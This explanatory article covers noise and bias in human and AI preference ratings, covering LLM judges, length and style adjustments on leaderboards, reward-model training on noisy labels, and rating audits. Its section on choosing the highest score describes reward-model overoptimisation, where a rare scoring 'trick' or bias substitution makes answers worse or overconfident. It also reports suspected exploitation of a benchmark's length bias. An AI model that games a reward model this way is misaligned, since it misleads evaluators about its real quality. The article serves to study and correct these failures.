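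Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A model wins 65% of its comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds. Its answers are all longer than the reference answers by one unit, and the formula estimates that each unit of length adds 0.4:

0.62 − 0.4 = 0.22, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%

But suppose half of the 0.4 comes from useful material. The fair deduction would then be 0.2, which gives adjusted log-odds of 0.42 and a win rate of 60%. Deducting the full 0.4 would therefore understate the model's win rate by 5 percentage points.

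A formula that adjusts for length attributes to length the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. For instance, a model may write longer answers on subjects it handles well, and those answers would win at any length. An adjustment of the same size for every question can also be too large for requests that need detail and too small for those that need one word.

After the adjustment, AlpacaEval's ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Companies' closed models generally moved up, partly because their answers were often shorter. The paper suggests that developers of open models had been exploiting the test's length bias, perhaps by training their models to write longer answers.

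### Style adjustment on public leaderboards

The human votes on Chatbot Arena also depend on answer length. In August 2024 its operators, LMSYS, added "style control" to the leaderboard (LMSYS, 2024). This method extends the Bradley–Terry formula with terms for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would rank if their answers matched on these features. On difficult questions, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to tie for first with a version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

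Arena's *sentiment control* explains that a later version also counts emojis and classifies each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a coefficient of 0.238 means that one extra unit of length would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%.

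Other leaderboards also adjust for such effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The adjustment for loading time is the easiest to defend, since a slow connection has no bearing on the quality of the text.

Whether to adjust a ranking for length and formatting depends on what the ranking is for. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept that style is part of what people prefer: "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." A numbered list, for example, can make a recipe easier to follow. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may want the unadjusted ranking, which reflects what visitors liked, while someone who wants to know which model reasons best may prefer the adjusted one, although it penalises models whose answers are longer because they are more complete.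 Publishing both rankings, as Chatbot Arena did in 2024, at least shows how much the adjustment changes them.

### Checking AI judges against people

Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. But if people have the same bias as the judge, that bias raises the judge's score, much as a medical AI scores higher when it copies the mistakes in its reference labels.

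Suppose the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs. People recognise all 50, but they also choose the longer answer in 10 of the other pairs, so they choose it 60 times, about as often as in PRIMEAPE. An AI judge that is always right agrees with people on 90 pairs, while one that makes the same 10 mistakes agrees on all 100. Developers who pick the judge with the highest agreement will therefore pick the biased one.

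AlpacaEval's rankings correlated more strongly with Arena's after AlpacaEval adjusted for length. This suggests that its AI judge had favoured length more than the Arena voters did, since otherwise removing the judge's preference should have made the two rankings agree less. But the voters also favoured longer answers, and the higher correlation can't show that they were right to do so.

Order can distort agreement in the same way. If the PRIMEAPE annotators chose answer A so often partly because it came first, then some of their agreement with AI judges that favour the first position came from this shared bias.

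AI judges can't validate each other. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three AI judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. All three leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the annotators. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In more than half of those cases, the annotator called a tie and the AI judges picked a winner. Each pair had only one annotator, so some of these disagreements could be the annotator's mistake, but the verdicts of five AI judges with similar biases are much weaker evidence than five independent judgments.

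An AI judge can give coherent reasons for its verdict whether or not the verdict is good. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read AI judges' written reasons, without seeing the question or the answers, and guess the verdict. When a judge had disagreed with the annotator, people's guesses still matched the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's only 2% of the time.

Who provides the human verdicts also matters. Three experts and five crowd workers (paid online annotators) had each scored the same summaries one at a time. Zhang and colleagues converted the scores into verdicts on pairs and tried to predict each person's verdicts. Their method predicted the experts' verdicts correctly 44% of the time and the crowd workers' 69% of the time when it used only the other people's verdicts. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the figure for experts to 65% and lowered the figure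 for crowd workers to 42%. The same AI judge could therefore look well or badly validated, depending on whom the developers had hired.

Removing position bias doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Cai and colleagues combined the order-corrected scores of 21 AI judges into a single ranking scale and tested whether it fitted human votes. For questions in languages other than English, the test rejected that scale every time there were enough votes to run it reliably. When they fitted a separate scale to those questions, it passed.

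Developers could measure an AI judge's agreement with people separately for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Agreement on the shorter choices is better evidence that the judge is responding to content, because a preference for length can't explain it. In the example with 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer would agree with people 60% of the time overall, but never when they chose the shorter one.

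## What a reward model learns from noisy ratings

Developers use comparisons of AI answers both to rank models and to train them. Errors in these comparisons can distort a reward model's scores, and so the behaviour of the language model trained on those scores. Random mistakes mostly make the scores less precise, but if annotators share a bias, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that bias favours.

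### From one comparison to a trained model

An annotator's choice between two answers may be wrong because the annotator misread one or preferred it for its length. The annotator may also want something different from the person who asked the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to stored notes about the person and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the unpersonalised one 42%. Existing reward models chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did, and matched the users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time.

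Training then adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a penalty called the loss. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give the standard formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the recorded winner)

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert score differences into probabilities. If A scores 2.2 points above B, the model predicts a 90% chance that people prefer A. A record that A won then adds 0.11 to the training loss, and a record that B won adds 2.30. The formula does not account for rating mistakes, so a record that B won adds the same amount whether the rater preferred B or chose it by accident.

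Each record also pushes the two scores apart or together. The push is as strong as the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite result, which is 0.1 for a record that A won and 0.9 for a record that B won. With 90 records for A and 10 for B, the pushes balance when the gap is 2.2:

90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9

So the learned gap reproduces the recorded win rate, whatever caused it.

Developers rarely collect 100 comparisons of the same pair of answers, so the reward model has to generalise from features that preferred answers share across many pairs, such as correct steps, a polite tone or technical vocabulary. This adds further errors, because a feature may have accompanied good answers in the training data without making them good.

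Finally, the language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training reinforces an answer just as much when its high score is a mistake.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose a share p of annotators have a settled preference for A, and every record has the same chance ε (epsilon) of showing the opposite winner. That chance is the flip rate. A then wins in this share of the records:

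recorded share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still has the higher score. Here are some other values for the same flip rate:

| Settled preference for A | Gap without flips | Recorded preference for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
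| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |
| 100% | No limit | 80% | 1.39 |

Randomly flipped ratings shrink large reward gaps the most. Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a careless one 90% of the time and to a dangerous one 99% of the time. A reward model trained only on these comparisons would score the dangerous answer 2.4 points (in log-odds) below the careless one. If about 20% of the ratings were flipped, the gap would be 0.3 points.

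Noise also makes small preferences harder to detect. If 55% of people prefer A and each rating has a probability ε = 0.2 of being flipped, about 53% of the recorded ratings will favor A. Distinguishing 55% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons, while distinguishing 53% takes about 1,100. For near-even pairs, noise multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 here.

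If every reward gap shrank by the same factor, this would do little harm, because developers could compensate. They usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the strength of this penalty. But flip rates probably differ between subjects. Suppose annotators make mistakes on 10% of pairs about everyday topics and 30% of pairs about medicine. A pair with a 90% settled preference would get a gap of 1.52 if it were about an everyday topic and 0.66 if it were about medicine, so training would improve the medical answers less. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a more general model, in which the chance of a mistake also depends on its direction. Mistakes that mostly favour one kind of answer, such as confident answers, act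 as a bias.

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels favor neither answer in any pair, and above 50% the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports rates above 50% for human comparisons of a simulated robot hand's movements, which contradicted the known reward formula in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. The raters may have judged something the formula ignores, such as how natural a movement looked, so these contradictions count as noise only if the formula is the right standard.

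*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for text on deliberately corrupted ratings. Benchmark results declined gradually as the share of random labels rose. The formula predicts this for moderate noise, because these benchmarks check which answer gets the higher score and ignore the size of the gap. A good benchmark result therefore doesn't show that the gaps between scores are right.

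### How accurate a reward model can look

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training, and these contain flips too. If the reward model picks the better answer in a share a of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators', then

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

As with faulty medical labels, even a perfect reward model can't score above 1 − ε. To find this ceiling, developers need the flip rate, which they can estimate from how often two annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that their training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

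(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.73, which gives ε ≈ 0.16

A reward model can then match at most about 84% of the held-back comparisons. One that matches 73% would actually be right about 84% of the time, as often as a single annotator.

This calculation assumes that each pair has one better answer, that annotators are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, and that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than independent ones would, and the true flip rate is higher than 16%. Uneven difficulty also raises the flip rate. Suppose 46% of pairs are obvious to everyone and annotators toss a coin on the rest. They still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but now 27% of the records are wrong and no reward model can be expected to score above 73%. The same agreement rate is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%, even if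 the other assumptions hold.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and compared 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 68% of the time. If both verdicts have the same flip rate, that rate is 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is probably too high, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as not choosing the same side. With 75 pairs, the 68% also has a margin of error of about 11 points.

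Participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. The difference could be chance, but the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which is close to the 74% that participants themselves repeated. By the formula above, the flip rate for strong preferences is about 15%, and the reward model's accuracy without flips would be about 83%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 46 repeated pairs.

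AI judges don't necessarily agree with each other more than people do. Chittepu and colleagues used a reward model called UltraRM to compare language models' answers. When they checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on 512 questions, the two agreed 69% of the time.

### When 60 people prefer one answer and 40 the other

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41. As with the earlier 73–27 split, this may mean that everyone leans slightly towards detail, or that 60 people firmly want detail and 40 firmly want brevity. When each annotator judges the pair once, both situations produce the same records. The loss is then the same for any pair of scores, so training gives the same result either way. Lamparth and colleagues make the more general point that many different rewards fit the same preference data, however large the sample.

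The two situations lead to very different results for users, because a trained language model doesn't give detailed answers to 60% of people and brief ones to 40%. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, the best possible language model follows this rule, where k is the strength of the penalty:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / k)

Suppose the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, and k is 0.1. After training, the odds in favor of the detailed answer are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes it 98% of the time. Nobody loses much if everyone had only a slight preference, but if there were two opposed groups, 40% of users almost always get the answer they didn't want.

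This also affects the estimated flip rate. If 84% of annotators firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other, two random annotators agree 73% of the time even though nobody has made a mistake. The "flips" would then be a minority's real opinions, and a reward model that reached the 84% ceiling would not reflect them.

### A shared bias survives any amount of data

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Random label flips can't produce this result, because they would leave the split at 50%. The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is 0.40, and a cautious developer might attribute the gap to chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin falls to 0.04, which makes the developer more certain of a gap that has nothing to do with quality.

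If annotators show the same preference for longer answers across the whole dataset, the scores that fit best are quality plus a bonus for length. A longer answer can then beat a better one. Suppose people judging only the content would choose the longer answer 45% of the time, which is a score gap of −0.20. Adding a length bonus of 0.41 makes the gap +0.21, and the longer answer wins 55% of the time.

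A reward model that shares its annotators' bias matches more of their choices, so testing it on held-back comparisons by the same annotators doesn't reveal the bias. An AI judge with the same bias also matches more of their choices.

A reward model can learn a bias only if its input includes what the bias depends on. It scores each answer separately, with no information about which one the annotator read first, so it can't learn position bias directly. If developers randomise the order, position bias acts much like random flips in the preference labels and shrinks the gaps between the model's scores. The model can learn length bias, because its input includes the full text of each answer.

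*Beyond Binary Preferences* found, surprisingly, that systematically shifting the ratings did less harm than randomising them. Average scores on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 without added noise. This may be because the shift was the same whatever the answers contained, in which case the reward model would have had no feature to connect it with. The result doesn't suggest that a shared preference for longer answers would be equally harmless.

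### What reward models have learned about length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that reward models tend to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite each answer twice, once to add a feature such as wordiness, list formatting or jargon, and once without it, so that both versions were rewrites. They tested four reward models and three AI judges, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

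Some of the content changed along with the style. In the paper's example of wordiness, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Some of the 39.4% must also come from noise in the human judgments, since a majority vote of three raters can easily go either way when two answers differ only in style.

The 89.5% is less alarming than it looks, because people liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. It also doesn't prove that training exaggerated the annotators' preference for lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points. A reward model always ranks the higher score first, so if two answers are otherwise equal, even a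 tiny bonus makes the one with the list win every time.

The results for jargon are better evidence of a mistake by the reward models. In the training sample, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. Jargon had probably accompanied good answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Averaged over all five features, a reward model favored the added features (a correlation of +0.36 with its choices), while people mildly disliked them (−0.12).

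Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems, where an answer's length doesn't affect whether it is correct. For each problem, the models compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words on average, and then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. An unbiased model should do equally well on both comparisons. An older model, based on the language model DeBERTa, was no better than chance on the first but often chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred the short wrong one.

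The makers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. In a broader set of answers, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for one of the newer ones. Those correlations also reflect any real advantage of longer answers, so the mathematics test is better evidence of bias. Together, the results suggest that length bias is common but not inevitable, and that its direction depends on the training data.

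Other shared tastes may be harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. An annotator who rewards confidence and agreement could teach a reward model to do the same, although these tests didn't trace either bias to particular ratings.

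### How many labels in public datasets are wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public collections:

| Collection | Who supplied the labels | Labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
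| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. A classifier, trained on other examples from the same collection, estimates the probability of each possible label. Cleanlab flags an example when the classifier gives a different label an unusually high probability. For the label "good", that means at least the average probability of "good" among examples labeled "good". The estimated noise is the fraction of examples flagged, and nobody rechecked the labels by hand.

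A flagged label is one that the classifier couldn't predict, which is different from a mistake. This difference matters most for HH-RLHF and SHP, which have the two highest figures. They record which of two answers won, while the first three collections contain ratings of single answers, such as how helpful an answer is or how severe its harm would be. Pan and colleagues' method evaluates one answer at a time, and their count for HH-RLHF is twice the 160,800 comparisons in its public training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into one "good" answer and one "bad" answer.

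Splitting comparisons this way creates apparent errors even if the annotators are perfect, because the better of two terrible answers gets the label "good" and the worse of two excellent answers gets the label "bad". Suppose answers vary randomly in quality, annotators always choose the better one, and the classifier measures quality perfectly. A quarter of all answers would still be labeled "good" while in the bottom half of the quality range, or "bad" while in the top half. Cleanlab would flag the clearest of these mismatches, about 11% of all answers.

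Real classifiers do worse, and because some questions get better answers than others, an answer's own text is even less useful for predicting whether it won. If the classifier can't predict the labels at all, its estimates are all close to 50%, and Cleanlab flags about half of the examples. So even if annotators made no mistakes, this procedure could produce any figure from about 11% to 50%, a range that includes both high estimates.

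*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes SHP as a set of Reddit posts, each with two replies written by people, where the reply with more community votes is the winner. Votes may depend on who saw a reply and whether it was funny. A classifier that predicts that the most informative reply will win would flag pairs where a less informative one won, even though the votes correctly record what the community liked.

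If 39% of the HH-RLHF labels were random flips, no reward model could match more than about 61% of the dataset's held-out comparisons, so if one does clearly better, the estimate is too high. If 47.8% of the SHP labels were flips, a reward model would need about 500 times as many comparisons to learn close pairs as it would with clean labels.

The low noise estimates, conversely, could be too low, because Cleanlab can miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. If the AI that labelled UltraFeedback consistently preferred long answers, a classifier could predict its labels from length, and Cleanlab would flag few of them. Pan and colleagues nonetheless treat PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback as reliable ground truth in their later experiments because the estimated noise is low.

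### Flipping labels on purpose

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know exactly how many are wrong. Chittepu and colleagues did this with an unusual kind of label, which they call a preference over preferences. An annotator sees that A beat B and that C beat D, and says which preference is stronger. The researchers trained a language model directly on these labels to make the score gap larger for the stronger preference than for the weaker one. They used scores implied by the model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

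In one experiment, 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels were flipped at random. As the flips increased, the trained models won fewer comparisons against a baseline, and the gaps between their scores matched the differences between the original ratings less closely. But accuracy at picking the better answer barely changed, falling slightly for one version of the method and rising slightly for a second version that used many weak preferences.

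This experiment is poor evidence that ordinary reward models tolerate flipped labels. A flipped label wrongly marks C's lead over D as larger than A's lead over B, but it still correctly marks C as better than D. Even with 50% of labels flipped, the training data contained no new mistakes about which answer was better. The experiment does show that a model can stay accurate while losing information about the size of the gaps, much as the formula for random flips predicts.

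In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues made flips more likely when two preferences were about equally strong, as they might be with real annotators. A setting called temperature controlled the noise:

chance of a flip = 1 / (1 + e^(difference in strength / temperature))

Accuracy rose from 67.2% at the lowest temperature, 1, to 69.5% at the highest, 16, for one version, and from 80.6% to 84.3% for the other. The paper concludes that the method is robust to annotator noise and that labels for clearly different preferences remain largely unaffected. The second claim seems wrong for the highest temperature. The original ratings run from 1 to 10, so if preference strength is the difference between two ratings, it can be at most 9. Even at that strength, a label has a 36% chance of being flipped, and at a strength of 2 the chance is 47%. Most of the labels must have been close to random,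 so the stable accuracy suggests that accuracy hardly depended on them.

The labels affected the quality of the answers. Without added noise, the two versions won 62.4% and 57.8% of comparisons with the baseline. In the temperature experiment, they won between 54% and 59%.

### Choosing the highest score

Errors that average out across all answers don't do so among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a question, and the reward for each is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who could see the true quality would, on average, choose an answer 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is the expected maximum of 16 draws.

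The reward varies more than the quality does, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 rewards is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average each supplies half of this lead:

quality gained = 2.50 / 2 = 1.25

The chosen answer is better than average, but its score is also 1.25 too high. With more answers to choose from, both numbers grow.

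In this example, quality always improves as you choose from more answers, but more slowly than the scores do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a worse outcome in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, but the score from the large model eventually fell.

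Independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain this decline, but a rare large error can. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score, while its true quality is 2 below average. Few small sets of answers contain the trick, but most very large ones do:

| Answers to choose from | Quality gained, choosing by true quality | Choosing by reward, independent errors | Choosing by reward, with the rare trick |
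|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | About 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | About 0.8 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | About 0 |

A test set of 100 ordinary answers would contain about one trick, so the reward model could look accurate and still be unsafe to optimise against.

Recent experiments show that the damage depends on the bias and on how developers use the reward model. Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose from 64 answers to each question. For general questions, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question averaged only 0.10, ignoring its direction. If rewards and lengths followed a bell curve, the chosen answer would differ from the average length by about 0.23 standard deviations (2.34 × 0.10). On mathematics problems, removing the part of the reward models' internal signal associated with length raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1%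 to 62.8%, so length bias caused only a few of the wrong choices there.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, against one of the same reward models for 600 steps. Ordinary training changed neither its accuracy nor how confident it sounded, so optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always do visible harm. When they then subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, the answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

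Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as one bias replacing another. When longer answers no longer earn higher rewards, training shifts the model towards something else that the reward model overvalues, and these reward models do give higher scores to answers without expressions of doubt. Brevity itself could be a simpler contributing cause, since a model that has to write less may drop its caveats and reasoning first. Either way, a test on existing answers would have missed the change, because the overconfident answers appeared only after training. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, and none of the papers reported the evidence needed to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

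## What averaging, repeat ratings and reweighting can repair

A developer whose reward model has learned its annotators' mistakes can collect more ratings, rewrite the questions or give some annotators more weight. These remedies address different faults, so it makes sense to start with a noise audit to find out which faults the ratings have.

### How to audit a rating project

Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation should give people who do the same job one realistic problem, ask each for a precise answer and look at the spread. A project that scores AI answers from 0 to 100 could draw 100 answers at random from its normal work, because a hand-picked set of very good and very bad ones would make agreement look easy. Ten annotators would then work through these steps:

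| Step | What it reveals | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores all 100 answers without seeing the others' scores | Total noise, and its split into level noise and pattern noise | 1,000 |
| After a delay, everyone scores 30 of them again | Occasion noise | 300 |
| Everyone scores another 30 again under reworded instructions | The effect of wording | 300 |

Prices for human ratings vary a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives $2–5 per comparison, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10–0.70 per pair for its own small team, at 10 seconds to 5 minutes each. At those prices, 1,600 ratings would cost $160 to $8,000, a small part of the budget for a project that buys 100,000 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that auditing every item would be too expensive and suggest repeating a small subset.

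Here is the calculation with invented results, in squared points:

total noise² = average squared distance of a score from that answer's mean = 200

level noise² = variance of the ten annotators' averages = 50

pattern noise² = 200 − 50 = 150

occasion noise² = half the average squared gap between first and second scores = 120 / 2 = 60

stable pattern noise² = 150 − 60 = 90

Suppose the squared gap averages 200 for reworded items and 120 for items repeated with the original wording. The 120 would have appeared without any rewording. If the new wording lowers scores by 6 points on average, that bias accounts for another 36 (6 squared). The remaining 44 comes from differences in how people react to the new wording. Without the plain repeats, all 200 would look like an effect of wording.

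The delay between repeat ratings should be long enough for people to forget their first answers, but over a long delay their standards can change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.54. The paper suggests that the annotator had become more critical with practice, in which case the disagreement would reflect learning as well as noise.

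Changing two things at once in a repeat rating saves money but makes the results harder to interpret. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers again after a delay, with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, so neither time nor order can have mattered much. If the ratings had moved more, it would have been impossible to tell whether the delay or the new order was responsible. The annotators also rated some pairs of identical answers, which is a cheap way to catch people who aren't reading.

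Repeat ratings should continue throughout the project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that agreement on the tone of political texts in Setswana fell from 92 to 60 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) over successive batches. Annotators had always confused "negative" with "neutral", because criticism in Setswana is often indirect. In the later batches they confused all the labels more often, which looks more like inattention.

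An audit should also check each quality separately. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), two annotators, one Italian and one German, were fairly consistent when they repeated their ratings of overall quality (kappas of 0.72 and 0.80) and grammar. For "contextual gap", a label for missing context, kappa was 0.04, which is little better than chance.

Level noise can be overestimated when each person labels only a few items. Kejriwal and colleagues collected 10,000 labels from 244 crowd workers, who marked sentences as plausible or implausible. Excluding workers with few labels reduced level noise, eventually to below 0.05, but barely changed pattern noise. Much of the level noise was probably due to chance rather than to less active workers being harsher or more generous than the rest. About half the sentences were plausible, so even identical workers would have averages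 that differed by about 0.16 if each labelled 10 random sentences, and by about 0.05 if each labelled 100.

Repeating the ratings cannot show whether annotators understand a question in the same way, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they interpret the criteria.

### What averaging removes

If each annotator independently picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err:

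3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

For a majority of five, the figure is 5.8%. But suppose that in some pairs the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, so each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing it. Adding annotators then makes the majority more likely to be wrong:

| Annotators | Majority wrong, if each errs 20% of the time | Majority wrong, if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
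| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68.3% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 84.6% |

Averaging scores also reduces independent noise but not shared bias. The expected squared error of an average is bias² + noise² / number of judges. With a shared bias of 5 points and independent noise of 12, the expected squared error is 25 + 144 = 169 for one judge and 25 + 9 = 34 for the average of sixteen, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 25.

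The 10.4% figure also depends on errors being spread evenly over the pairs. If 60% of pairs are obvious and annotators guess at random, with even odds, on the rest, each annotator is again wrong 20% of the time, and taking a majority vote does not lower that rate, however many annotators vote.

Asking the same AI judge again is even less useful than asking more people. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an AI system that graded 15 students' handwritten exams twice, using the same written rubrics. The two sets of grades were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement), and both were higher than the human grader's. Averaging them would not show whether the AI was too generous or the human too strict.

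### More judges or more items

A budget of 600 ratings could buy one rating for each of 600 answers or three for each of 200. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, more answers are better. Suppose the answers' true quality has a variance of 400 and the squared noise is 200:

one rating each: 400/600 + 200/600 = 1.0, a standard error of 1.0 points

three ratings each: 400/200 + 200/600 = 2.3, a standard error of 1.5 points

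For a fixed number of ratings, noise adds the same amount of error to the average whether each answer is rated once or several times, but repeat ratings cover fewer answers and so give a smaller sample of what the model writes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with real ratings, rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. For emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading the ratings over more items was better in all 15 budgets it tried. Extra labels on the same item also helped, but the second improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

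For training a reward model, too, labelling new pairs is usually better than repeating ratings. By the earlier rule for weak preferences, a label with flip rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. At a 20% flip rate, 3,000 single labels are worth 1,080 clean ones, while the same 3,000 ratings grouped into 1,000 majority votes of three are worth 627. But the new pairs have to be good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs hardly improved its reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

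Some evidence instead favors collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to study when a measured difference between two AI models would show up again in a new test. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer ratings on more items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for how each person rates across items, the best number of raters per item on one measure rose from 40 to 100 for a dataset on AI safety and from 9 to 20 for one on toxic language.

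These results probably differ because the studies measure different things. An average over many items can be accurate even when each rating is noisy, but comparing a model with people item by item requires a reliable human rating of each item. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a sensible compromise for MultiPref, a preference dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers compared each pair. It trains on one randomly chosen rating per pair and tests against the majority of all four.

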